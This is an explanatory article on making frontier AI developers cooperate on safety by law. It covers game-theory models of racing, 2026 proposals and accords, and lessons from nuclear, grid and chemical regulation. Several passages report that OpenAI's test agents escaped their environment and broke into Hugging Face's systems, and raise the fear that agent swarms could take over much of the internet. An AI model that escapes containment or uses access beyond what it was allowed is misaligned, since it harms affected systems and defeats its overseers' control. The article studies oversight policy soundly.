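# Forcing AI Developers to Cooperate on Safety by Law

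## What compelled cooperation is and why it is proposed for AI

Compelled cooperation is safety work that a company does with a public authority or a rival because a law, an order or a credible threat of either forces it to. Governments have long demanded it of reactor operators, drug makers and car manufacturers. In 2026 politicians, scientists and some company heads began to propose it for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. Laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

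In one of two kinds of compelled cooperation, a developer gives a public body, or evaluators whom that body appoints, reports, access, tests or some control over release. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to impose duties of this kind on OpenAI and its competitors. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that one of these duties was to give prompt written notice whenever a model gets round its security controls.

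Developers cooperate when they share hazard information, test jointly, follow common standards or agree to delay. By mid-September OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind had been talking for several weeks about coordinating on safety, according to a Bloomberg report that Asianet Newsable summarised. The talks were voluntary. Cooperation would be compelled if a statute required the three companies to run the same tests and share the results with one another.

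### Instruments and legal force

An overseeing authority, meaning a public body with legal power to demand cooperation and punish refusal, can ask for a little or a lot. From mildest to strongest, its instruments are roughly these:

1. A duty to report. The developer must send the authority an incident report, a notice of a serious safety event, within a set time.
2. A duty to admit evaluators. An independent evaluator, a body outside the developer, examines its models and safety practices. Some bills would require evaluators to hold a licence.
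3. Common standards. Every developer must run the same tests and meet the same thresholds.
4. Joint work. Rivals must test together, or pass on what they learn about a hazard.
5. Ordered delay. A model waits until it has passed a check. OpenAI's list for Congress included a gate of this sort, an evaluation of the model's alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) before deployment.
6. Suspension. The authority blocks a model or takes it out of use, if need be by an emergency order, which is quick to issue and limited in time. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covers a call for blocking powers that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in June.

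The ranking is approximate, because evaluators with access to every training run could burden a company more than a two-week delay would. The strong instruments also depend on the mild ones, since an authority that receives no reports has little basis for ordering a suspension.

The force of each of these measures depends on its legal source. A statute binds every company it covers and can set penalties, but a legislature has to pass it first. An order under an existing power is faster because an official applies a law that is already in force, as the US government did with an export order in June 2026. However, the old law may fit the new problem badly. Where a company needs a licence to operate, the government can attach conditions to it, and the company loses the licence if it breaks them.

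A "voluntary" promise made under threat is harder to classify, because it is compelled only to the extent that the company believes refusing will lead to legal requirements. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* lists its four layers: internal controls on models in training and in use, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that reads the resulting reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, described it as an effort to sidestep new government rules. The accord barely counts as compelled, because it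 contains no penalties and the closest it comes to a threat is a line saying that over time "it may make sense to codify" the steps, quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

### Why rivals may not cooperate unprompted

Companies already have reasons to make safe products, because unsafe products drive away customers, damage reputations and attract lawsuits. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) acknowledge these incentives but argue that competition can still push safety below the level that the companies themselves would prefer. If one developer cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals fall behind and come under pressure to cut theirs.

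The table below illustrates the trap for two developers, A and B, who each choose to be careful or to rush. The figures are invented profits in millions of dollars, with A's listed first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 300, 300 | 100, 400 |
| A rushes | 400, 100 | 200, 200 |

If B is careful, A earns 400 by rushing and 300 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 200 by rushing and 100 by being careful. Either way, A earns 100 more by rushing, and B faces the same payoffs. So both rush and earn 200 each, although each would have earned 300 if both had been careful.

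Now add an authority that fines a developer for rushing. Write *p* for the chance that it detects and punishes the offence, *F* for the fine and *G* for the gain from defecting, which here is 100. A developer that cares only about expected profit will be careful if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose the fine is $600 million and the authority catches one offender in ten. The expected penalty is $60 million, which is less than the gain from rushing, so both developers still rush. If the authority catches one in four, the same fine carries an expected penalty of $150 million. Rushing then yields $250 million instead of $400 million against a careful rival, and $50 million instead of $200 million against a rival who also rushes. Being careful is the better choice in both cases.

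*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for data protection, using illustrative figures in rupees. Compliance costs 10 crore (100 million) a year, the maximum fine is 250 crore and the loss of reputation is another 100 crore, so a company complies once the chance of being punished exceeds about 3 per cent. The weak point is therefore the regulator's ability to detect breaches. But in this model a company is punished only if a breach happens and the regulator finds it, so a developer that skips a test and has no breach pays nothing. Reports and evaluators matter because they can expose the skipped test before anything goes wrong.

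Raising *F* instead has a limit. Askell and colleagues note that a company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe whose cost would exceed its assets.

A penalty also changes what each developer expects of the other. Askell and colleagues name five things that favour cooperation: trust that the other side will cooperate, a large gain if both do, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small reward for exploiting a cooperator, and a bad result if both defect. A fine directly shrinks the reward for exploiting a cooperator and worsens the result of joint defection. It can also build trust, because each developer knows the other faces the same fine. There is some evidence that developers lack this trust. An article in Lawfare quotes one market-leading developer as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier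 verifiably did the same.

The table makes the developers choose once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on a measure of the disaster risk that the firms run by racing:

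- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), permanent restraint from a level start cannot hold, because either firm gains by racing.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not.

With *g* = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a risk level of 0.9, between the two cutoffs, and one firm slightly ahead. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit if it races throughout, but 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. It therefore races, although two evenly matched firms at that risk level would both do better by holding back.

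This is more hopeful than the table, since rivals who fear a common disaster sometimes restrain themselves without government involvement. It also suggests that in the middle band a government might only need to make each firm's restraint visible to the other. But in the model, disaster matters only as lost profit for the two firms. They ignore harm to everyone else, so they may race at a level of risk that the public would not accept.

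The table's first omission is private knowledge. A developer can hold a stronger model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. When Fudenberg and Koh add such a lag, restraint in the middle band holds only if the lag is short enough, because a long lag lets a developer that cheats build a lead before its rival can respond.

Developers may also honestly disagree about risk, and a fine does not settle that disagreement. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 points each. Two who always choose the unsafe option each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance that disaster does not wipe out their winnings. The two strategies are equal at a disaster risk of about 13 per cent. A developer who puts the risk at 5 per cent expects 64.6 points if both rush, so it prefers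 that to both being safe. If it put the risk at 30 per cent, it would expect only 47.6 points and would prefer that both be safe. A developer with the lower estimate would see a fine for rushing as a penalty on speed that it considers worth the risk. The regulator may know no more about the risk than the developers do, and Askell and colleagues warn that a regulator who cannot measure risk may be too strict as easily as too lax.

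### The public concern of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and informed the public on 21 July.

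On 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: the July incident, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (Amodei, 2026). The incident hurt nobody and did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *We Must Pace the Frontier* uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take the time to make them safe, and outsiders confirm that they have. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

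The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which Amodei thought might need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. The law firm Holland & Knight gives an example of such a limit: if a model showed a specified ability, such as breaking into software unaided at a certain success rate, its developer would need certain safety certificates before developing it further. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

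Other company heads answered within days, and The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected the replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and saw no need to wait for legislation. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction, said the details needed work, and pointed to his company's earlier proposal for an industry standards body. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies in control.

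Amodei's critics also disagreed with one another. David Sacks, an investor, asked why companies that wanted to slow down didn't simply do so. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial racing is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when the plan's author led the company that was winning. Karpf's objection counts against voluntary pacing but not against pacing by a public authority.

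The American public was also uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was too quick, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. Eight in ten respondents wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) put support for more regulation at 66 per cent, up six points since December 2025.

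Public support for more regulation does not show which kind people want. Navigator's respondents put the most trust in independent experts from outside government and industry, which comes closest to support for a duty to admit evaluators. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey, very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

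### The case for existing law and voluntary work

Opponents of new compulsion note that much of what people fear from AI is already a crime. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that enforcing existing law after the fact should remain the main way to police illicit conduct that AI makes possible. Opponents can also point out that companies acted without any new statute in 2026, when OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, and three rivals opened safety talks. New rules also carry risks. Askell and colleagues, who do not oppose regulation, concede that bad rules can discourage innovation and even increase danger, and that AI companies can move abroad fairly easily.

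Enforcement after the fact works well for fraud but much less well for harm that nobody can reverse or that is too large for the responsible company to pay for. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and many of the people a failure would hurt are not customers. Even the 2025 framework, which argues against using tort liability (lawsuits for damages) for this purpose, accepts that sound governance must compel developers to bear at least some of the costs they impose on others.

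The record of voluntary cooperation is most persuasive on giving outside evaluators access, which a company can do without waiting for anyone else, as Anthropic did. It is least persuasive on long delays. Even the developer that said it would expect to stop made that conditional on its rivals verifiably stopping too.

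## Nuclear plants and the electric grid: industry safety bodies backed by a regulator

American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s. North American electricity companies have written reliability rules for one another even longer, and those rules became binding in the United States in 2007. A federal regulator backs each arrangement. They are probably the closest existing models for the safety cooperation that AI developers discussed in 2026, except that a nuclear or power company that refuses to cooperate can lose its insurance, pay a large fine or have to shut a plant.

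### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate. The commission called for strict government standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

According to the National Academies, eight senior utility executives had already formed a committee in April 1979 to direct the industry's response. The industry's *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* proposed a body that would set benchmarks for running a plant well, evaluate plants and share operating experience among companies. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened that December, and every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to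 it since.

The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), uses more than a hundred interviews to explain how an industry of isolated companies came to police itself. Its main answer, reflected in the title, is that another bad accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor, so each company's future depended on its least careful peer. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, adds a financial reason, which is that reactor owners in effect insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act, the law governing liability for nuclear accidents.

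Both reasons explain why a company would want other companies inspected, but they don't explain as well why it would accept a harsh inspection of its own plant. INPO needed other kinds of pressure to get companies to accept that.

### Inspections, ratings and insurance

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors, a team usually had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing the report. They also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO matches industry salaries, which a government inspectorate usually can't do.

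Each plant then gets a rating from 1 (best) to 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) dates the ratings to 1983 and defines a 5 as a level at which the margin of nuclear safety is "substantially reduced". A 5 would lead to a shutdown, but no plant has received a 5 since the late 1980s.

The public never sees the ratings, but at an annual conference INPO's president reveals every plant's grade to the chief executives in a private room. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of plants were rated 1, 40 to 50 per cent were rated 2, and 10 to 15 per cent were rated 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants rated 1.

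The ratings also affect what a company pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, sees INPO's assessments and charges lower premiums for better plants. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its coverage. INPO can also complain to a company's board and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership, though as of 2007 it had never suspended a member.

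Between visits, companies report what goes wrong to INPO, which describes the system in its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The most urgent reports are due within six business days of discovery. INPO screens the reports and sends lessons to every member. Members must follow the recommendations in its two highest grades of notice, and the next inspection team checks whether the plant has acted on them. Members also agree not to use what they learn for competitive advantage.

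The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, runs its own inspections and can fine an operator or close a plant. Its *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO let NRC staff read INPO's plant reports on condition that they kept them confidential. The NRC would pursue an INPO finding itself only if the finding was a significant safety problem and the NRC had no reasonable alternative. INPO must make sure that the NRC hears of any breach that a company is legally required to report. The two bodies have since updated the agreement, and *Coordination Meeting on Training–Related Issues* (Miller, 2023) cites a version dated 1 December 2022. The NRC still checks compliance with the law, while INPO measures plants against a higher standard.

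### Peach Bottom: what the regulator added

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO responded with more inspections, meetings and letters. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors and complained of a "generally complacent attitude", but the problems continued.

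According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency's regional office learned on 24 March 1987 that people had seen control room operators sleeping on duty. A week later the NRC ordered the company to shut down the plant's one running reactor within 36 hours; the other was already down for refuelling. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported testimony that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once all dozed at the same time.

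The company now needed the NRC's permission to restart, which gave INPO's opinion much more weight. INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned the company's recovery plan. INPO visited again in October 1987 and found "little clearly demonstrable action" on holding corporate managers accountable, according to the campaign group TMI-Alert. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. In August 1988 the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, its largest until then. Its *Order and Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1988) also covered individual operators. The commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to lift the shutdown order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

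According to its notice, the NRC ordered the shutdown because of the information of 24 March, although INPO sometimes gets the credit. By then INPO had known about sleeping workers for more than two years, but it could not fix the problem until the NRC stopped the plant from earning money.

The lost earnings were also a far bigger penalty than the fine. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at 63 per cent of capacity, which was typical in the early 1980s, would have produced about 11 million megawatt-hours over two years. If each megawatt-hour brought in $10 more than it cost to generate (an assumed figure), the closure cost about $110 million, nearly 90 times the fine.

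### Davis-Besse: when both layers failed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, despite INPO's regular evaluations and the NRC inspectors who worked at the site.

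The NRC had also missed a chance to find it sooner. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year, but then let it run until mid-February. The closure would have let the company look for cracks in the same part of the reactor. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company the expense had strongly influenced the decision to delay.

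INPO spread the lesson of Davis-Besse well, but only after the hole had been found. It called the case a defining moment and blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture. It told every plant to discuss the case with its managers, periodically assess its own attitude to safety, and track down any unexplained abnormal readings. All the plants had done so by 2007. In 2003, INPO also began specialist visits to check this type of reactor for leaks and corrosion.

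Critics had warned for years that the NRC relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, took its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". James Ellis, a former head of INPO, made the point more mildly in a presentation, calling self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

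### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Plant performance improved. In the early 1980s, according to INPO, a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its potential output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven. Median output was above 93 per cent at the end of 2024, though emergency shutdowns had increased in late 2023 and early 2024.

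It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every American operator joined, leaving no comparison group. Wolak and Taylor, who compare risk regulation in nuclear power and finance, treat INPO as one of several reasons for the industry's record. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience and some weak plants closed. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a direct reason to keep reactors running. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it concerns reliability more than the risk of a meltdown.

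Reliability helps explain why companies cooperate. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Six a year would cost a plant $60 million, so much of what INPO asks for pays for itself.

New reactor companies have not yet seen those savings. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors took part in INPO's supplier programme. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

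Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". His description may be fair for the existing fleet, but it is a poor reason to inspect less if newcomers can stay outside INPO.

### Direct orders after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. This time the NRC used its legal powers directly. On 12 March 2012 it issued three orders:

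- Every plant had to be able to keep its reactors and stored fuel cool after an extreme natural event, even if all its reactors lost power at once.
- Plants with containment designs like those at Fukushima had to have reliable vents to relieve pressure.
- Every plant had to have reliable instruments for measuring the water level in its spent fuel pools.

The first order divided the response to a disaster into phases. A plant would begin with its installed equipment, switch to portable pumps and generators kept on site, and then bring in equipment from elsewhere that could sustain the response indefinitely. Operators had to comply by the end of 2016 at the latest. The NRC left the choice of pumps to them. The industry wrote a compliance guide called FLEX, which the NRC endorsed in August 2012.

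For the last phase, the operators jointly set up two emergency equipment centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, which were ready in 2014. Each holds several sets of pumps, generators and other equipment, with standard connections that fit any plant, and can deliver to any reactor site in the country within 24 hours. The NRC had given each company the same duty without ordering them to work together, and sharing was much cheaper than having every company buy its own reserve.

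Operators had cooperated on what the NRC required, but in 2019 the NRC decided to require less than its staff had proposed. When it turned the order's main requirements into a permanent rule, the commissioners voted 3–2 to drop a provision that would have made plants protect the equipment against newly calculated flood and earthquake risks.

### The grid: industry rules with legal force

Electric utilities founded the North American Electric Reliability Council in 1968, three years after a huge blackout in the north-east. Its rules were voluntary. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not cut back far enough. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the situation was. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

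A joint task force of the two governments found that companies had broken several of the voluntary rules. Its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties. Congress did this in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, which required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. In July 2006 FERC chose the existing council, which became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The first 83 standards became binding in June 2007.

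A standard now goes through these steps:

1. A drafting team, mostly of industry experts, writes it. Utilities, generators, large customers and other interested groups vote on it, and it needs a two-thirds majority, weighted by group. NERC's board then adopts it.
2. FERC decides whether to approve it. The standard must be just, reasonable and in the public interest, and FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical judgement.
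3. FERC cannot rewrite a standard, but it can return one. In April 2012 it sent back a provision on when utilities may plan to cut off customers, because the wording was too unclear to enforce. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject.
4. Regional bodies audit companies on NERC's behalf and take reports from companies that find their own violations. NERC files proposed penalties with FERC, which can review them. FERC can also investigate a company itself.

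The 2005 Act set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. In October 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a February 2008 blackout. One of its engineers had switched off protective equipment while looking for a fault at a substation, and the resulting failure spread across much of the state.

The system's speed depends heavily on FERC. Gunmen attacked a substation in California in April 2013. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and FERC approved one that November. Cold-weather standards took far longer. After a freeze caused power cuts in Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation, but most of it stayed voluntary. In February 2021 another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and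 businesses in Texas, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August. Winterising power stations is more complicated than guarding substations, but a firm deadline in 2011 could have produced a rule years earlier.

The evidence that binding standards prevent large blackouts is weak. The eastern grid has gone 23 years without another failure on the scale of 2003, but it also went 38 years between the blackouts of 1965 and 2003, almost entirely under voluntary rules. Companies have also installed better sensors and software since 2003. And in September 2011, when the standards were already in force, a cascading failure cut off about 2.7 million customers in San Diego and nearby areas.

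Binding rules also produce a lot of paperwork. Public Utilities Fortnightly reported that NERC's backlog of unprocessed violations had grown into the thousands. In 2012 FERC accepted a simpler process for minor violations, in which the company fixes the problem and NERC records the fix without imposing a penalty.

### Candid reporting and public accountability

That change eased a problem that every safety reporting system has. Companies and their employees have a reason to keep quiet if a report can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity. INPO addresses this by keeping reports confidential. In its chapter of the NRC report, it says that frank conversations with plant staff depend on an assurance that INPO will use the information privately and constructively.

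An American appeals court protected this arrangement. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for INPO reports. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the court ruled that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally publish. The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) explained that a different test applied to information a company had to provide. A company could therefore sometimes keep more information secret by volunteering a report than by submitting it under an order.

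Because INPO kept its findings secret, people who lived near the Peach Bottom plant could not know that INPO had found workers asleep there in 1984. Citizens' groups that obtained INPO's reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire said the reports described problems the NRC's licensing process had never addressed. In a memorandum, INPO defended confidentiality partly by arguing that publication might create political pressure on the NRC to act on INPO's findings, but people who live near a reactor may see that pressure as a reason to publish.

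The NRC publishes its own grades. *NRC Annual Assessment* (Davies, 2026) reports that in 2025 the agency put five of 95 reactors in the second of its five performance categories, which meant extra inspections. The NRC's public grades and INPO's private ones have coexisted for decades, so some publicity is compatible with candid peer review. That doesn't prove that INPO could safely publish its own reports. However, the evidence that secrecy keeps reviews candid comes mostly from people inside the system, who also benefit from the secrecy.

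The grid has another reason for secrecy, which is that details of cybersecurity violations might help attackers. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards but withheld the company's name. Journalists identified it as Duke Energy. In 2020 the staffs of FERC and NERC decided to stop publishing cybersecurity cases altogether because of the risk of helping attackers. That risk makes it sensible to withhold technical details, but hiding a company's name is harder to justify once the company has fixed the weakness.

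Candour is a good reason to protect individual employees and the details of their conversations, but a much weaker reason to keep a serious, unresolved problem from the authority that could order a shutdown. The 2007 agreement allowed NRC staff to read INPO's reports, but staff also needed time to read them and the will to act on them. The NRC once told INPO that budget limits might restrict its monitoring of INPO's work.

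### How far the models fit AI developers

Like the nuclear operators of 1979, frontier AI developers are few, and the public may blame all of them for an accident at one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the heads of rival companies were soon debating whether the whole industry should slow down. Developers could lend staff to a joint inspection body, as reactor operators do, or admit the licensed evaluators that some bills in Congress propose.

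But INPO's inspectors can draw on more established knowledge than inspectors of AI developers could. Most American reactors belong to a few well-understood types, and after decades of operation an inspector knows what a good control room looks like. Some grid standards are even more concrete, such as the minimum distance between a tree and a power line. AI developers have no comparable agreement on which tests show that a model is safe, and their methods change quickly. A team of experienced people from rival companies could still find careless work, but it would have a harder time giving a model a numerical rating that everybody accepted.

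Sharing is also riskier for AI companies. In 1979 most electric utilities had their own territories and did not compete for customers. Frontier developers do compete, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn things worth billions of dollars. INPO's members kept sharing safety information after parts of the electricity market opened to competition, which is encouraging. But those members mostly sell the same product, and knowing how a rival maintains its pumps does not help a company take that rival's customers.

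The incentives differ too. A nuclear operator loses money the day a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, whereas an AI developer that skips a safety test may gain a few weeks on its rivals and lose nothing unless something goes wrong. The developer also has no mutual insurer that could put it out of business by withdrawing cover.

A reactor operator needs a licence, and the NRC can suspend operations under it, as it did at Peach Bottom. The biggest legal gap for AI is that the United States has no routine licence for training or releasing a frontier model, so an AI version of INPO would have no similar power behind it. It might get no further than INPO did between December 1984 and March 1987, when INPO knew what was wrong at Peach Bottom and kept sending letters without getting the problems fixed.

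A legislature could fill that gap without copying the whole nuclear system. The 2012 orders may be the easiest part to adapt, because they set an outcome and let the companies choose the method. An authority could require every developer to show that it can find and stop a runaway group of AI agents within a set number of hours. Developers might then pay for a shared response team, as reactor operators paid for the centres in Memphis and Phoenix. This approach would need realistic drills and an authority able to judge them, but not an agreed definition of a safe model.

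Writing AI safety standards the way the grid does would bring in the industry's expertise, but a two-thirds vote could let the companies block or weaken a standard. An AI regulator would therefore need FERC's power to demand a standard by a deadline. Ten years passed between the 2011 freeze and a mandatory cold-weather standard, and several generations of frontier models can appear in two years.

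## Chemicals and medicines: laws that make competitors share safety work

European law makes competitors that sell the same chemical share some of their safety work, and American law does the same for competitors that sell the same medicine. Under the European rule, an agency can step in when a company won't cooperate. The American rule originally had no good remedy for that, and at least one drug company appears to have used the rule to delay its competitors. Congress changed the rule in 2019.

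### One substance, one set of tests

The European Union's main chemicals law, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), is usually called REACH, for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it in the EU. The company registers by filing a dossier on the substance's hazards, which must include more tests as the company's volume reaches 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

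If ten companies each tested the same solvent, they would spend ten times as much and use ten times as many animals to get the same answer. REACH therefore allows new tests on vertebrates only as a last resort. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which has run a British version of REACH since Brexit, calls the principle "one substance, one registration" in *Legal provisions to avoid unnecessary testing*.

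A company that wants to sell a solvent already on the market goes through these steps:

1. It asks ECHA who has registered the solvent, and ECHA puts it in touch with them. In REACH's first decade, companies registering the same existing substance found one another through a substance information exchange forum, or SIEF.
2. It asks the earlier registrants for the studies it needs. If a relevant study on vertebrates exists, the newcomer must ask for it and may not repeat the test. It can choose whether to ask for other studies.
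3. It negotiates a price. Under the forum rules in *Article 30 Sharing of data involving tests* (2019), the owner of a study has a month to prove what it cost. Both sides must make "every effort" to share the cost in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way, and they split it equally if they cannot agree. After payment, the owner has two weeks to give permission to refer to the study.
4. It joins a joint dossier. One company, the lead registrant, files the common hazard data for everyone. Each company files details of its own business separately.

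Permission to refer lets a company rely on a study that still belongs to a competitor. The owner recovers some or all of its money but cannot use the study to keep others out of the market. Twelve years after a company files a study summary, other registrants can use it without paying. American pesticide law similarly requires companies to share studies in return for payment, a system the Supreme Court considered in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984).

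REACH also limits what competitors can learn from one another. They may exchange technical data but not their production capacities, sales volumes or market shares, and European competition law still applies to them. A company that doesn't want competitors to know it is entering a market can negotiate through a representative who keeps its name secret. It can also file some data separately if joint filing would reveal sensitive business information, cost too much, or commit it to studies it disagrees with, but it has to explain why.

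### Splitting the bill

When companies of different sizes share a dossier, "fair" cost sharing needs a more precise definition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) requires them to itemise their costs, and a company has to pay only for the data it needs for its own registration.

Suppose companies A, B and C register the same solvent. In this example, which uses invented figures, all three need basic tests, which cost €300,000. Only companies registering more than 1,000 tonnes need long-term animal tests, which cost €600,000.

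| Company | Tonnes a year | Share of basic tests | Share of long-term tests | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2,000 | €100,000 | €300,000 | €400,000 |
| B | 1,500 | €100,000 | €300,000 | €400,000 |
| C | 50 | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 |

If the three companies had split the whole bill equally, C would have paid €300,000, mostly for tests it did not need. When a fourth company, D, joins with 50 tonnes a year, it pays €75,000, a quarter of the cost of the basic tests, and the other three each get €25,000 back.

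Even this split is hard on small companies. C pays €2,000 for each tonne it sells in the first year, while A pays €200. A split based on sales would be easier on them, but C would then have to tell A how much it sells, or both would have to trust an outsider with their sales figures.

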